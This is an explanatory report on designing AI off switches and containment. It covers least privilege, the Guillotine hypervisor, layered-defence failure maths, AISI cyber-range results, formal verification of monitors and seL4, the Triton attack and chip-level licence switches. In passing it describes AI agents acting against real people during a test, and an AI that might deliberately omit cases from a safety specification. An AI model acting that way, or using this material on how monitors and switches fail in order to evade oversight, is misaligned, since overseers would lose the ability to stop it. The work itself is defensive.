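Several old design principles reduce what an attacker can reach. *Protection of Information*, a set of notes on these principles, includes least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the permissions it legitimately needs. The shop could let its agent propose changes to one repository but not publish them to the live site, and let it rent only small servers from an approved list. These restrictions limit the damage from a mistake and reduce the number of services the agent can send requests to, and so the amount of code whose flaws it could exploit.

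Another of these principles is to share as few mechanisms as possible. The engineer should therefore change the agent's permissions and operate the off switch from an account the agent doesn't use, and should use that account for nothing else. If she also reads bug reports with it, an attacker who takes it over through a malicious report gains control of the switch too.

The company can also build a one-way control channel, which only carries commands from a supervising service to the agent's machines. The agent then can't exploit a flaw in how the supervisor handles incoming messages, because it can't send any. The company still needs to know what the agent is doing, so another one-way channel can carry records out to a place where the agent can't edit or delete them. These records partly consist of text the agent wrote, which could mislead the person or program reading them. A program that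 reads them is therefore safer if it can raise an alarm or halt the agent but can't give it more access.

A system also needs a rule for what happens when a check fails to run. The safe default is to refuse the request. For the switch itself, TechTarget recommends what amounts to a dead man's switch, which may limit the agent instead of halting it. Stopping by default lets anyone who can overload the checking service stop the agent's work. That is an acceptable risk for an agent that fixes bugs, but it might not be for one that runs hospital equipment.

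Needless refusals also weaken a limit in practice. *Protection of Information* warns that people will find a way around any protection that is too inconvenient. One easy way is to lend the agent a key.

### Guillotine

In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) apply many of these principles in a design for running a model that might be malicious. They propose a new kind of hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines. They have not built it, and it would need specially designed processors.

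An ordinary hypervisor shares processor cores with the software it confines, and this sharing can leak information about the hypervisor. Guillotine runs the model on one set of cores and the hypervisor on another. The hypervisor also has its own memory, which is not physically connected to the model's cores. Control wires that the model can't use run from the hypervisor's cores to the model's, and they let the hypervisor pause the model, examine or change its memory, and cut its power. The hypervisor can also prevent the model's cores from running any code that was not there at the start.

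To use a network, a disk or one of the specialised chips that do most of its computing, the model writes a request in a small area of shared memory. The hypervisor checks every request, as Anderson required, and operates the device itself if the request is acceptable. It can also be simpler than an ordinary hypervisor because it doesn't have to share cores among several users or imitate hardware for them. Mickens and colleagues want engineers to prove mathematically that its code is correct.

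Guillotine has six levels of isolation, from normal operation under supervision to the physical destruction of the machines. At the third level, the model loses all its connections, but its cores stay on so that people can examine it. At the fourth, everything loses power and a mechanism physically disconnects the cables, which people can later reconnect. The hypervisor can move the model to a stricter level without permission, but it can never move it to a looser one. It also exchanges regular signals with a control console, and if either side stops receiving them, the system goes offline.

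Seven administrators share the console. Any three can impose a stricter level, but relaxing one takes five. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of deceiving each administrator, independently of the others. The chance of deceiving at least five is about 0.02%, while the chance of deceiving at least three, which is enough to force a needless halt, is about 2.6%. Preventing a halt also requires deceiving five. But one convincing message might deceive several administrators at once, so the true chances could be much higher.

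Mickens and colleagues state that Guillotine's trusted computing base, the parts people would have to trust, includes the hypervisor's software, the special chips, the physical safeguards and a detector that decides when the model is misbehaving. They treat the detector as a black box and leave its design to others. The detector is probably the weakest part of the proposal. If it is another trained model, nobody can analyse it completely, so it fails Anderson's size requirement. Guillotine might then carry out every order to halt perfectly, yet a misbehaving model could keep running because no order came.

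Guillotine would also confine the shop's model better than the shop's agent. The model's cores could not run newly written programs, so the company would have to test the agent's code on other machines with their own limits. If the hypervisor lets the agent use the cloud account, any servers the agent rents would also be outside Guillotine.

### What extra layers add

Companies often respond to doubts about one safeguard by adding others. If three layers each fail 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three fail together with a probability of 0.01³, or once in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a common cause that defeats all three. The probability is then

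0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.001,

or about once in a thousand. Nearly all of this comes from the shared failures, so a fourth layer with the same weakness would make almost no difference. Reducing the shared portion from a tenth to a hundredth would lower the probability to about one in ten thousand.

Each general kind of weakness in these systems can cause several protections to fail together. A flaw in the isolation code can expose every machine that relies on it. A stolen administrator's credential may work on the operating system, the virtual machines and the credential service. Many companies manage all their machines, permissions and records through one service, so anyone who controls that service controls all of them. A deceived operator can turn off any layer of protection she has permission to change.

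Repeating a check doesn't help much if it keeps missing the same things. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic ran its automated monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time and missed 20 every time. These results imply an average detection rate of at least 23% per run. If the misses had been independent, ten runs at that rate would have left only about three attacks undetected. Instead 20 went undetected, so the monitoring evidently had blind spots that running it again did not remove.

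Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that an attacker has to defeat all the layers in a single try. With a 1% chance of success at each of three independent layers, defeating all three at once takes a million tries on average. But an attacker who can keep the access gained at each layer needs only about 100 tries per layer, or 300 in total. This is a strong reason to use credentials that expire quickly and to rebuild machines regularly from a clean copy, since both can remove that access.

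Small chances add up over many attempts, too. If each attempt has a 0.0001 chance of finding a usable flaw, and the attempts are independent, the chance of finding one in 10,000 attempts is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Real attempts aren't independent. Repeating a failed idea gains nothing, while learning from a failure can make the next attempt more likely to succeed.

Detection can reduce the number of attempts an attacker gets. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a flaw, and each failed attempt has a 1% chance of alerting the company, which then permanently shuts the attacker out. His chance of finding a flaw before he is shut out is only about 1%, however many attempts he is willing to make. Detection gives less protection if he can search his own copy of the software for flaws, because the company can't see those attempts.

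### How the attacker has changed

Ten thousand careful attempts would take a skilled person years, but AI models can work in parallel, and they have improved quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long a human expert would need for the cybersecurity tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, that time was 16 minutes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this time was doubling every eight months, which is growth of just under threefold a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year.

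Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks that take people longer than eight hours, and did so on every attempt, even with a limit on how much text it could process. AISI cautions that it has few long tasks and few measurements of how long people take to do them.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing complete attacks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small company's network, in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. Neither network had active defenders.

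AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, without planting a way in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that building it took five months. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. With so few runs, the true success rates could still be well below 100%.

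According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models achieved their goal of gaining administrative control of a simulated company's research systems, although the company kept its management systems separate from those systems and used a dedicated workstation for administrators. An attacker with that control could typically change the limits on those machines or prevent their owner from stopping them.

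The attack was also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 a run, 10,000 runs would cost about $1.7 million, which a government or a large criminal group could afford.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. Nobody was watching the network, one of Windows' stronger protections was off, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The models also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public users. But according to Help Net Security, AISI thinks bigger budgets, better tools or a human guide could improve the models' results.

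Three months earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had rated GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity ability "Critical", making it the first model to receive that rating. OpenAI's rules apply the rating to a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

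The evidence included a perfect score on a test of exploiting known flaws. Because Astra might have encountered those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. The operating system is one place a company might put an off switch.

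Irregular's outside assessment, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, was more cautious. It concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The two companies may just define "hardened" differently. Zero Energy supports OpenAI's rating, although a small simulated network with no defenders is a limited test of the second condition.

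OpenAI's safeguards make it harder for outsiders to use these abilities. Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each of 20 independent requests had an 8.5% chance of succeeding, there would be an 83% chance that at least one succeeded. OpenAI therefore adds separate programs that look for misuse, and restricts the most advanced features to approved users.

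These safeguards will matter less if similar abilities spread to models whose parameters anyone can download and modify. In July 2026, AISI found that two leading models of this kind performed about as well on cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI thinks such models may reach abilities comparable to those shown in the Zero Energy test in 2027. Safeguards against outside users also don't help when the attack comes from the developer's own agents, as in the Hugging Face incident.

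### What defenders can do

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview took a few weeks to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. AI News' *Anthropic keeps new AI model private* reports that one of them had been in the FreeBSD operating system for 17 years and could give an outsider complete control of some servers. Anthropic gave about 50 partners, including Microsoft and Google, early access to the model through its Project Glasswing programme. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* puts the total after a month at more than 10,000 serious flaws.

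If repairs made a usable flaw ten times harder to find, the chance of finding one in 10,000 independent attempts would fall from 63% to about 10%. But nobody knows how many flaws remain. A repair protects only those who install it, and attackers can study a published repair to learn about the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy results by advising organisations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days". Many organisations will find that difficult, especially with old systems they can't easily update.

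Models can also look for mistakes in how a company has set up its systems, and AISI has used them to check its own research platform. The configuration error in Zero Energy shows that experts can miss such mistakes when building a network specifically to resist attack.

The defender's other advantage is choosing the architecture. An attacker can use only the connections, accounts and programs the company has provided, and the company can remove many of them. An agent can't exploit a flaw in a service it can't reach, directly or indirectly. AISI relied on this in the Zero Energy test, which it ran with no internet connection. In an earlier test with internet access, its agents had acted against real people and organisations. AISI then paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design, according to its *Building a more secure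 environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Detection also still seems useful. GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, but scored almost the same in Irregular's tests of avoiding detection (52% versus 51%). Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre pointed out that Zero Energy provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. However, there was no security team involved, so it doesn't show whether a model could evade one.

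Some researchers want to move the switch out of software. Forzani (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, argues that software safeguards are vulnerable because they operate at the same level as the model they are supposed to limit. This is a good argument against putting the stop in the agent's own program, but a weaker one against putting it on a separate machine that the agent can't contact.

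A company can do a lot without new hardware. It can put the switch in an account that the agent's credentials can't open, give the agent's machines no connection to the computer that controls that account, and put the agent's credentials on a dead man's switch, so that they stop working unless they are renewed. These limits will sometimes block useful work, such as renting a larger server for an urgent repair, so the company will have to decide in advance who can make an exception and for how long.

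## Can anyone prove that a switch cannot be overridden?

An attacker may still break a switch that testers could not. A mathematical proof can cover every possible attempt, including those by an attacker far more capable than the testers. But it guarantees only the exact statement proved, and only if the machine behaves as the proof assumes.

No general method can prove that an arbitrary program, AI or otherwise, will never do harm, but engineers can prove that a monitor enforces certain kinds of limit on a program. They have also proved much of what is needed to show that a halt signal will stop a program on a single computer, provided the hardware works.

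### Predicting harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no program can reliably tell whether a superintelligent machine will harm people. The argument relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

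Suppose somebody had a perfect harm checker, which could take any program with its input and always say correctly whether running it would harm anyone. Take any program T that has no contact with the outside world, and write a new program that does two things in order:

1. Run T.
2. Carry out an action known to harm people.

The new program reaches the second step only if T finishes, so a checker that could always determine whether the new program is harmful could also determine whether T finishes. This is the halting problem, and Turing proved that no program can solve it for every T. A perfect harm checker therefore can't exist.

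Many press summaries presented this as proof that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge disagreed. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) traces the argument to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, and points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs. Particular programs can be easy to predict, such as one that prints a sentence and stops. Likewise, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

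Alfonseca and colleagues try to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This reply is less helpful for the online shop's coding agent, whose job is to write and run new programs. But the company can enforce a stated limit without judging every script correctly, by running only scripts that come with a proof that they stay within it. It will refuse some harmless scripts, but it won't run one that breaks the limit.

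The theorem does not rule out an off switch either, because Alfonseca and colleagues define containment strictly. Under their definition, a control strategy has to block the machine when there is reason to predict harm and allow it to run otherwise. A timer that ends every program after ten minutes works without predicting harm. It would stop the two-step program above whether or not T would ever have finished, and so would a power cut. But the timer would also stop harmless programs, and it would not prevent harm done before the ten minutes were up, which could happen if T finished after nine.

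Alfonseca and colleagues give an example of how much easier it is to stop a program than to predict it. Among very simple machines with only five internal states, the longest-running one then known to stop on its own took 47,176,870 steps. About 40 others seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. A counter that cut off each machine after 50 million steps would have stopped them all, without anyone having to prove which ones would run forever.

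Undecidability doesn't prevent engineers from determining whether an agent can disable the timer, because that question concerns only one timer on one machine.

### Limits that a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked what a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program and halt it. Reference monitors, firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. Such a monitor can observe what the program has done and what it is about to do, but not what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

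Schneider proves that a monitor of this kind can enforce a limit only if the limit meets three conditions:

- Whether a run breaks the limit depends on that run alone, not on a comparison with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the limit, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a limit of this kind a safety property. It requires that some specified bad thing never happens.

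The rule "Never spend more than $100" meets all three conditions. The monitor keeps a running total and allows a purchase only if the total would stay at or below $100. If the coding agent has spent $90 and requests a $15 service, the monitor halts it before the payment goes through.

A monitor can't enforce "never cause harm" as easily as it can prevent overspending, because not every harm has a recognisable step just before it. Suppose the agent changes a line of the checkout code. Whether this harms customers depends on what they do next week and on what would have happened without the change, but the monitor can observe only the edit. If a blind customer later finds that she can't pay, halting the agent at that point won't undo the change.

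The company can enforce a substitute, such as "never publish code to the live site without approval". Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter limit also enforces the looser one it implies, but forbids some acceptable runs too; the strictest limit forbids the agent from running at all.

| Limit on the coding agent | Can a monitor enforce it by watching and halting? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
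| Never spend more than $100 | Yes | The purchase that would break the limit is visible in advance |
| Never send a message after reading a customer file | Yes | The monitor only has to remember whether the agent has read one |
| Reveal nothing about customers through its messages | Not exactly | This depends on what the agent would have sent if the data had been different |
| Finish the database conversion eventually | No | An unfinished conversion could still finish later, and halting prevents that |
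| Never cause harm | No | The harm may appear long after the step that caused it |

The rule about customer files adapts Schneider's example to the shop. It needs a monitor with just two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". If the agent tries to send a message in the second state, the monitor halts it. A rule against acting after a stop signal has the same form, so a monitor can enforce it too.

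A monitor can't enforce a rule that every stop signal eventually arrives, because a late signal might still come. A dead man's switch replaces that rule with one that forbids the agent to act more than ten minutes after the last renewal. Any violation would then be an action at a specific time, and the monitor can halt the agent before it happens.

A monitor can enforce a limit only if the limit is a safety property, but that isn't enough. The monitor still has to be tamper-proof and check every relevant step, as Anderson required, and Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside the system. The monitor must also be able to stop whatever would break the limit, which rules out some limits that involve time. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource, which a monitor can't enforce because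 it can't stop time from passing.

The spending limit has the same problem if the agent rents a server by the hour. Suppose the agent has spent $90 and the server costs $2 an hour. After five hours the bill reaches $100, and it keeps rising even if the monitor has halted the agent. The monitor must therefore be able to end the rental, or it must count the rental's full cost against the limit before allowing it.

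### What the seL4 proofs establish

A monitor usually depends on an operating system, and a flaw there could let the agent alter or ignore the monitor. seL4 is the best-known operating-system core that people have proved correct. It is a microkernel, which means it contains only the functions that need full control of the machine, such as keeping programs out of each other's memory.

By 2009, seL4's developers had proved that its C code matches a formal specification. They later extended the proof to the machine code for some processors, so nobody has to trust the program that translates the C into machine code. They also proved that the specification implies security properties, including integrity, which means that a program can't change data without permission, and confidentiality, which means that it can't learn data it has no permission to read. The proofs, which were checked by computer,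 also rule out whole classes of common errors that attackers often exploit, such as writing past the end of an area of memory.

Suppose the shop ran its agent and a small stop program side by side on seL4, and gave only the stop program permission to suspend the agent. If the permissions were correct, no program the agent wrote could alter the stop program or take away its permission, which is a guarantee that no amount of testing could provide.

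It would still not prove that the stop works. The stop program could itself contain a mistake, though it might be small enough to verify too. The program also needs processor time, which integrity doesn't guarantee. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists the correctness of a new scheduler, which decides when each program runs, among the proofs still in progress. The stop signal must also reach the machine.

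The proofs took a lot of work for such a small program. *seL4 from general purpose to proof information flow enforcement* describes a proof, covering 8,830 lines of C, about how information can flow between programs. *seL4 and capability kernels*, an unsigned set of notes, says the whole proof has about 400,000 lines for roughly 10,000 lines of code and took about 21 person-years. If those figures are right, each line of code needed about 40 lines of proof, and at the same rate a system with a million lines of code would take 2,100 person-years. Engineers therefore verify a small core and design the rest of the system so that bugs in it can't break the most important guarantees.

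seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains unproved:

- **Low-level code.** On ARM processors, the kernel has about 340 lines written directly in the processor's own instructions. The developers have reviewed them by hand but not proved them correct.
- **Start-up code.** The proofs begin once the kernel is in memory and in a sound initial state. They leave out about 1,200 lines that get it there.
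- **Hardware.** The processor has to work as the formal model predicts, and nobody may have tampered with it.
- **Devices with direct access to memory.** Such a device could overwrite the kernel, so it must be absent or well behaved. Engineers may have to verify the software that controls it. This matters for AI because network cards and the chips that run models usually have this kind of access.
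- **Timing.** The confidentiality proof doesn't cover information that leaks through how long operations take. A leak of this kind wouldn't let an agent alter its switch directly, but it might reveal the key that renews a dead man's switch.

The developers think these assumptions are much more likely to cause trouble than an error in the proof. Some properties also hold only for certain processors and settings, so a company that needs a different set-up may lose part of the guarantee. Trustworthy Systems lists three improvements as work in progress: a version for processors with several cores, which almost all servers use; protection against timing leaks; and a better model of how processors translate memory addresses.

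### The case for provably safe systems

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want guarantees of this kind for everything a powerful AI could use to do damage, from data centres to machines that make DNA. They propose that important hardware should run only proof-carrying code, meaning programs that come with a proof that they meet a specification. The hardware would check the proof and run the program only if the proof passed.

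Their proposal relies on the fact that a proof can be easy to check even when it is very hard to find. The checker for Metamath, a large library of formal mathematics, has only 300 lines of code. People wouldn't need to understand an AI's program or its proof, only the specification and the checker. An untrustworthy AI could write the program and the proof, because no AI, however intelligent, could produce a valid proof of something false.

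For the coding agent, this would mean attaching a proof to each script, for example that the script changes files only in one folder. The shop would not have to judge the agent's motives. Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect anyone to prove much about the language model behind the agent, because its inner workings are too messy. They hope that other AI tools will extract what a trained network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy case, far simpler than a coding agent, in which an automated method turned a network's learned algorithm for adding numbers into a short program. The researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, not only those in the training data.

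Tegmark and Omohundro also propose an off switch, based on an idea they credit to Anthony Aguirre. AI chips would need a steady supply of digital tokens to keep working, and each token would soon expire. The issuer could halt every system that depended on the tokens by ending the supply. This dead man's switch has a very short specification, which is that the chip does not compute without a valid token.

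They call provable safety the only path to controlling very advanced AI. They argue that if no proof of safety exists, some way to violate safety must exist, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. But a violation can exist and still be practically impossible to find. Suppose renewing the shop's dead man's switch takes a secret key of 128 binary digits. Nobody can prove that an attacker will never forge a renewal, because he might guess the key. The lack of an absolute proof doesn't make this switch unsafe, because even at a trillion guesses a second for a billion years, his chance of success would be less than one in ten billion.

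*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) allows for such cases by accepting either an outright proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure. Its approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

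They argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% a decade. The comparison supports using theory as well as tests, but bridge theory deals with steel and loads, and engineers have no comparable theory for predicting what a language model will do.

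When the coding agent converts the shop's order records to a new format, the world model could describe the database, and the specification could be that every order remains, with the same customer, items and price. A verifier could then prove that a conversion script meets that specification. Proving that a new checkout page won't harm customers would require a world model that includes the customers.

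### What nobody can specify

Critics focus on the world model and the specification. According to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules, and even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same point about biology and estimates that a proof of safety would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". This is a serious problem for one of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples, a DNA machine that works only when given a proof that its product is safe.

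Human operators are no easier to specify. Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to persuade, bribe or blackmail people, so they want hardware to enforce precise conditions instead of leaving dangerous decisions to a few individuals. An off switch can't avoid the problem this way, because it exists to let people stop a system for reasons nobody wrote down in advance. A proof that the chips halt when the issuer withholds tokens wouldn't show that the issuer will withhold them at the right moment, or that nobody will deceive the issuer into continuing to supply them.

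Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm is hard to define formally. They suggest using several specifications and world models, and making the models overestimate what could happen, so that errors fall on the safe side. This should work for known uncertainties, such as how heavily customers will use a server, but it can't help with an effect that nobody thought to include.

Tegmark and Omohundro reply that work can start before anyone defines harm, because simpler specifications would already be valuable, such as a guarantee that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agrees with most of the paper's specific points but draws a different conclusion. He accepts that engineers rarely use formal proof and that this is some evidence of how hard it is. However, he expects far more powerful adversaries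 within a decade, as well as AI systems that are much better at mathematics.

The two sides disagree less about off switches than about AI as a whole. *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to produce verified software, and objects only to treating this as a substitute for other safety work or for generally capable AI. The specification of a stop program, a credential service or a token checker needs no theory of biology. It can be limited to signals, permissions and program steps, which engineers already know how to describe formally.

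### When AI writes the proofs

Whether companies will verify more than a few small programs depends largely on how much of the work AI can do. Tegmark and Omohundro based their optimism on early results with Metamath. In 2020, an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of Metamath's theorems automatically, and in 2022, one from Meta proved 82.6%. These systems are far older than the models of 2026, so the figures probably underestimate what AI can do now. But they concern mathematics, and a proof about an operating system involves much longer chains of detail.

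Proof has also become more necessary since then, because AI models have become much better at finding flaws. A verified program has no flaws of the kinds its proof rules out, so even a better attacker can't find any.

If AI cut the labour of proof by a factor of 100, proving a kernel like seL4 correct would take one person about 11 weeks instead of 21 years, and a million lines of code would take 21 years instead of 2,100. This could make proof practical for software that changes often, such as the shop's agent program. Each change may break the old proof, and few companies could pay people to repair it every day. Checking would add little delay, because the operating system could remember which programs it had already checked.

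A specification can be wrong even if proofs become easier to produce. Suppose an AI proves that after a stop signal, the agent program ignores all further requests from the model. The proof may be flawless, but scripts that the agent started earlier can keep running because the specification does not cover them. An AI that writes both the specification and the proof could omit these scripts without anyone noticing, or do so deliberately. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want people to stay in charge of specifications, with AI helping them look for omissions.

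An agent could also attack the checker. If it found a flaw, it could get a false proof accepted, and guarantees that depended on the checker could no longer be trusted. seL4's developers reduce this risk by using a prover with a small trusted core, and a separate small program can recheck the prover's results. The shop would also have to run the checker somewhere the agent can't modify it. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that the security of their scheme rests on the hardware that checks the proofs.

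## Does moving the switch into hardware make it secure?

Moving a switch into hardware protects it from software attacks only if no software can change, bypass or control it. A spring or a simple electrical relay has no program to rewrite. But many devices that are considered hardware run their own programs, accept updates over a network, or can be controlled by anyone with the right digital key. Researchers have proposed several off switches for the chips that run AI models but have built very little so far. Industry has used hardware stops for much longer, and a 2017 attack on a chemical plant showed how one kind can fail.

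### Emergency stops in factories and plants

ISO 13850 is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for emergency stops on machines. ISO (1996) required the stop to override all other functions in every operating mode, without impairing anything meant to free trapped people. The 2015 edition, *Safety of machinery*, requires that a single human action trigger the stop and that it stay in force until someone deliberately resets it by hand. The reset must not restart the machine. The online shop's coding agent would break this last rule if it went back to its queue of bugs as soon as the engineer cleared an alarm.

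Some emergency stops cut the machine's power at once. Others bring the machine to a controlled halt before cutting the power. An immediate stop depends on fewer parts, but it can leave a heavy drum spinning without powered brakes. Perez notes that even on an escalator, a needless stop can injure riders because it takes effect immediately. A controlled stop avoids this, but it relies on the control equipment to work properly for a few more seconds, which is a poor assumption if someone has just attacked that equipment. A designer can get some of the benefits of both by having the switch start a controlled stop and an independent timer cut the power ten seconds later, whatever the control equipment is doing.

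Many plants also have valves that act as dead man's switches without any software. Electricity or compressed air holds the valve open against a spring, so when the power fails, the valve closes and stops the flow of fuel without anyone sending a command. Engineers have to choose the safe direction for each valve, since one that supplies cooling water usually needs to open when the power fails.

Large plants also have safety controllers that monitor readings such as pressure and temperature, and shut the process down if the readings become dangerous. Because these controllers are separate from the computer system that runs the process, a fault in that system should not disable the shutdown.

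### The Triton attack

In 2017, attackers got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with malware called Triton. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), they entered through the office network, moved to the network that ran the plant, and from there reached the safety system. Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues write in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) that the attackers were on the office network for at least a year before they reached the controllers. McMillan reports in *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System* that an analyst found they had begun writing the code by June 2016.

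In *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute and others designed Triton to stop the safety system from working while the plant appeared to run normally. Instead, Triton caused a fault, and the safety controllers twice shut the plant down automatically. The FBI attributes the fault to bugs in the malware. The plant's support staff did not at first suspect an attack, and Jeffries and colleagues report that the company called in security specialists only after repeated failures.

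The plant escaped physical damage because its controllers had a safe default of shutting down when they detected something wrong. This default protected the plant only because the attackers had made mistakes. Malware without those mistakes might have left the controllers running but unable to respond to an emergency. After the failure, the attackers went back to a file server to try to find out how the plant had responded.

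Each controller had a physical key switch on its front panel, which engineers set to "Program" when they needed to change its software. SecurityWeek reports that Triton could deliver its payload only if the switch was in that position. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* reports that the switch at this plant was set to "Program" and that the controller was also on the operations network. The plant already had a hardware switch that software could not turn, and it would have blocked the attack if someone had turned the key to another position and removed it.

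A separate device is therefore still open to software attack if people can reprogram it over a network. The FBI advises plants to keep safety systems on isolated networks, lock the controllers in cabinets, keep track of the physical keys, and sound an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode. Data should leave the safety system only through a one-way gateway. Jeffries and colleagues also recommend protections that contain little or no software, such as safety logic built from relays and valves that open under pressure.

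Updates create another problem. Triton exploited a previously unreported flaw in the controllers, and the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, released a corrected version in June 2018. Almost four years later, the FBI warned that plants were still using older, vulnerable versions. A safety device that nobody can reprogram can't be repaired either, so designers have to choose between a device that must be right from the start and one that an attacker might also be able to change.

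### Thousands of switches on one chip

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) chooses fixed circuits. He proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across each AI chip, where each block would perform a simple operation the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data. Each block is a dead man's switch, which Petrie prefers to a stop signal because nobody can reliably send a signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

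A block works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so its operation doesn't work.
2. The block generates a nonce, which is a random number it will use only once. The chip's owner passes the nonce to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with its private key.
4. The block checks the signature against the matching public key, which the manufacturer has built into its wiring. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
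5. Each operation the block permits reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its operation until a new licence arrives.

The nonce prevents an owner from reusing an old licence, since the next licence has to match a different number. The public key can only check signatures, so someone who took the chip apart and read the key could not use it to forge a licence.

The blocks would take up little room. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. For 10,000 blocks, that makes

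10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

which is 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. This treats a transistor in a block as taking up the same space as any other. It also leaves out the work of fitting 10,000 blocks into the layout, which Petrie accepts could complicate the physical design.

A nonce has 128 binary digits, and Petrie calculates the chance that a new one happens to match a nonce the authoriser has already approved. His footnote assumes 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licences per block per day for five years, and gives a total of 36 trillion earlier licences. The factors actually multiply to

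1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 trillion.

The larger total would be about right for 10,000 blocks per chip, so he may have changed one number and not the other. The conclusion holds either way. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible nonces, so the chance of a match is about one in 10²⁵ with the larger total and one in 10²⁶ with the smaller. Even if 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips generated a new nonce every second for five years, the chance of a single match would be about one in six million.

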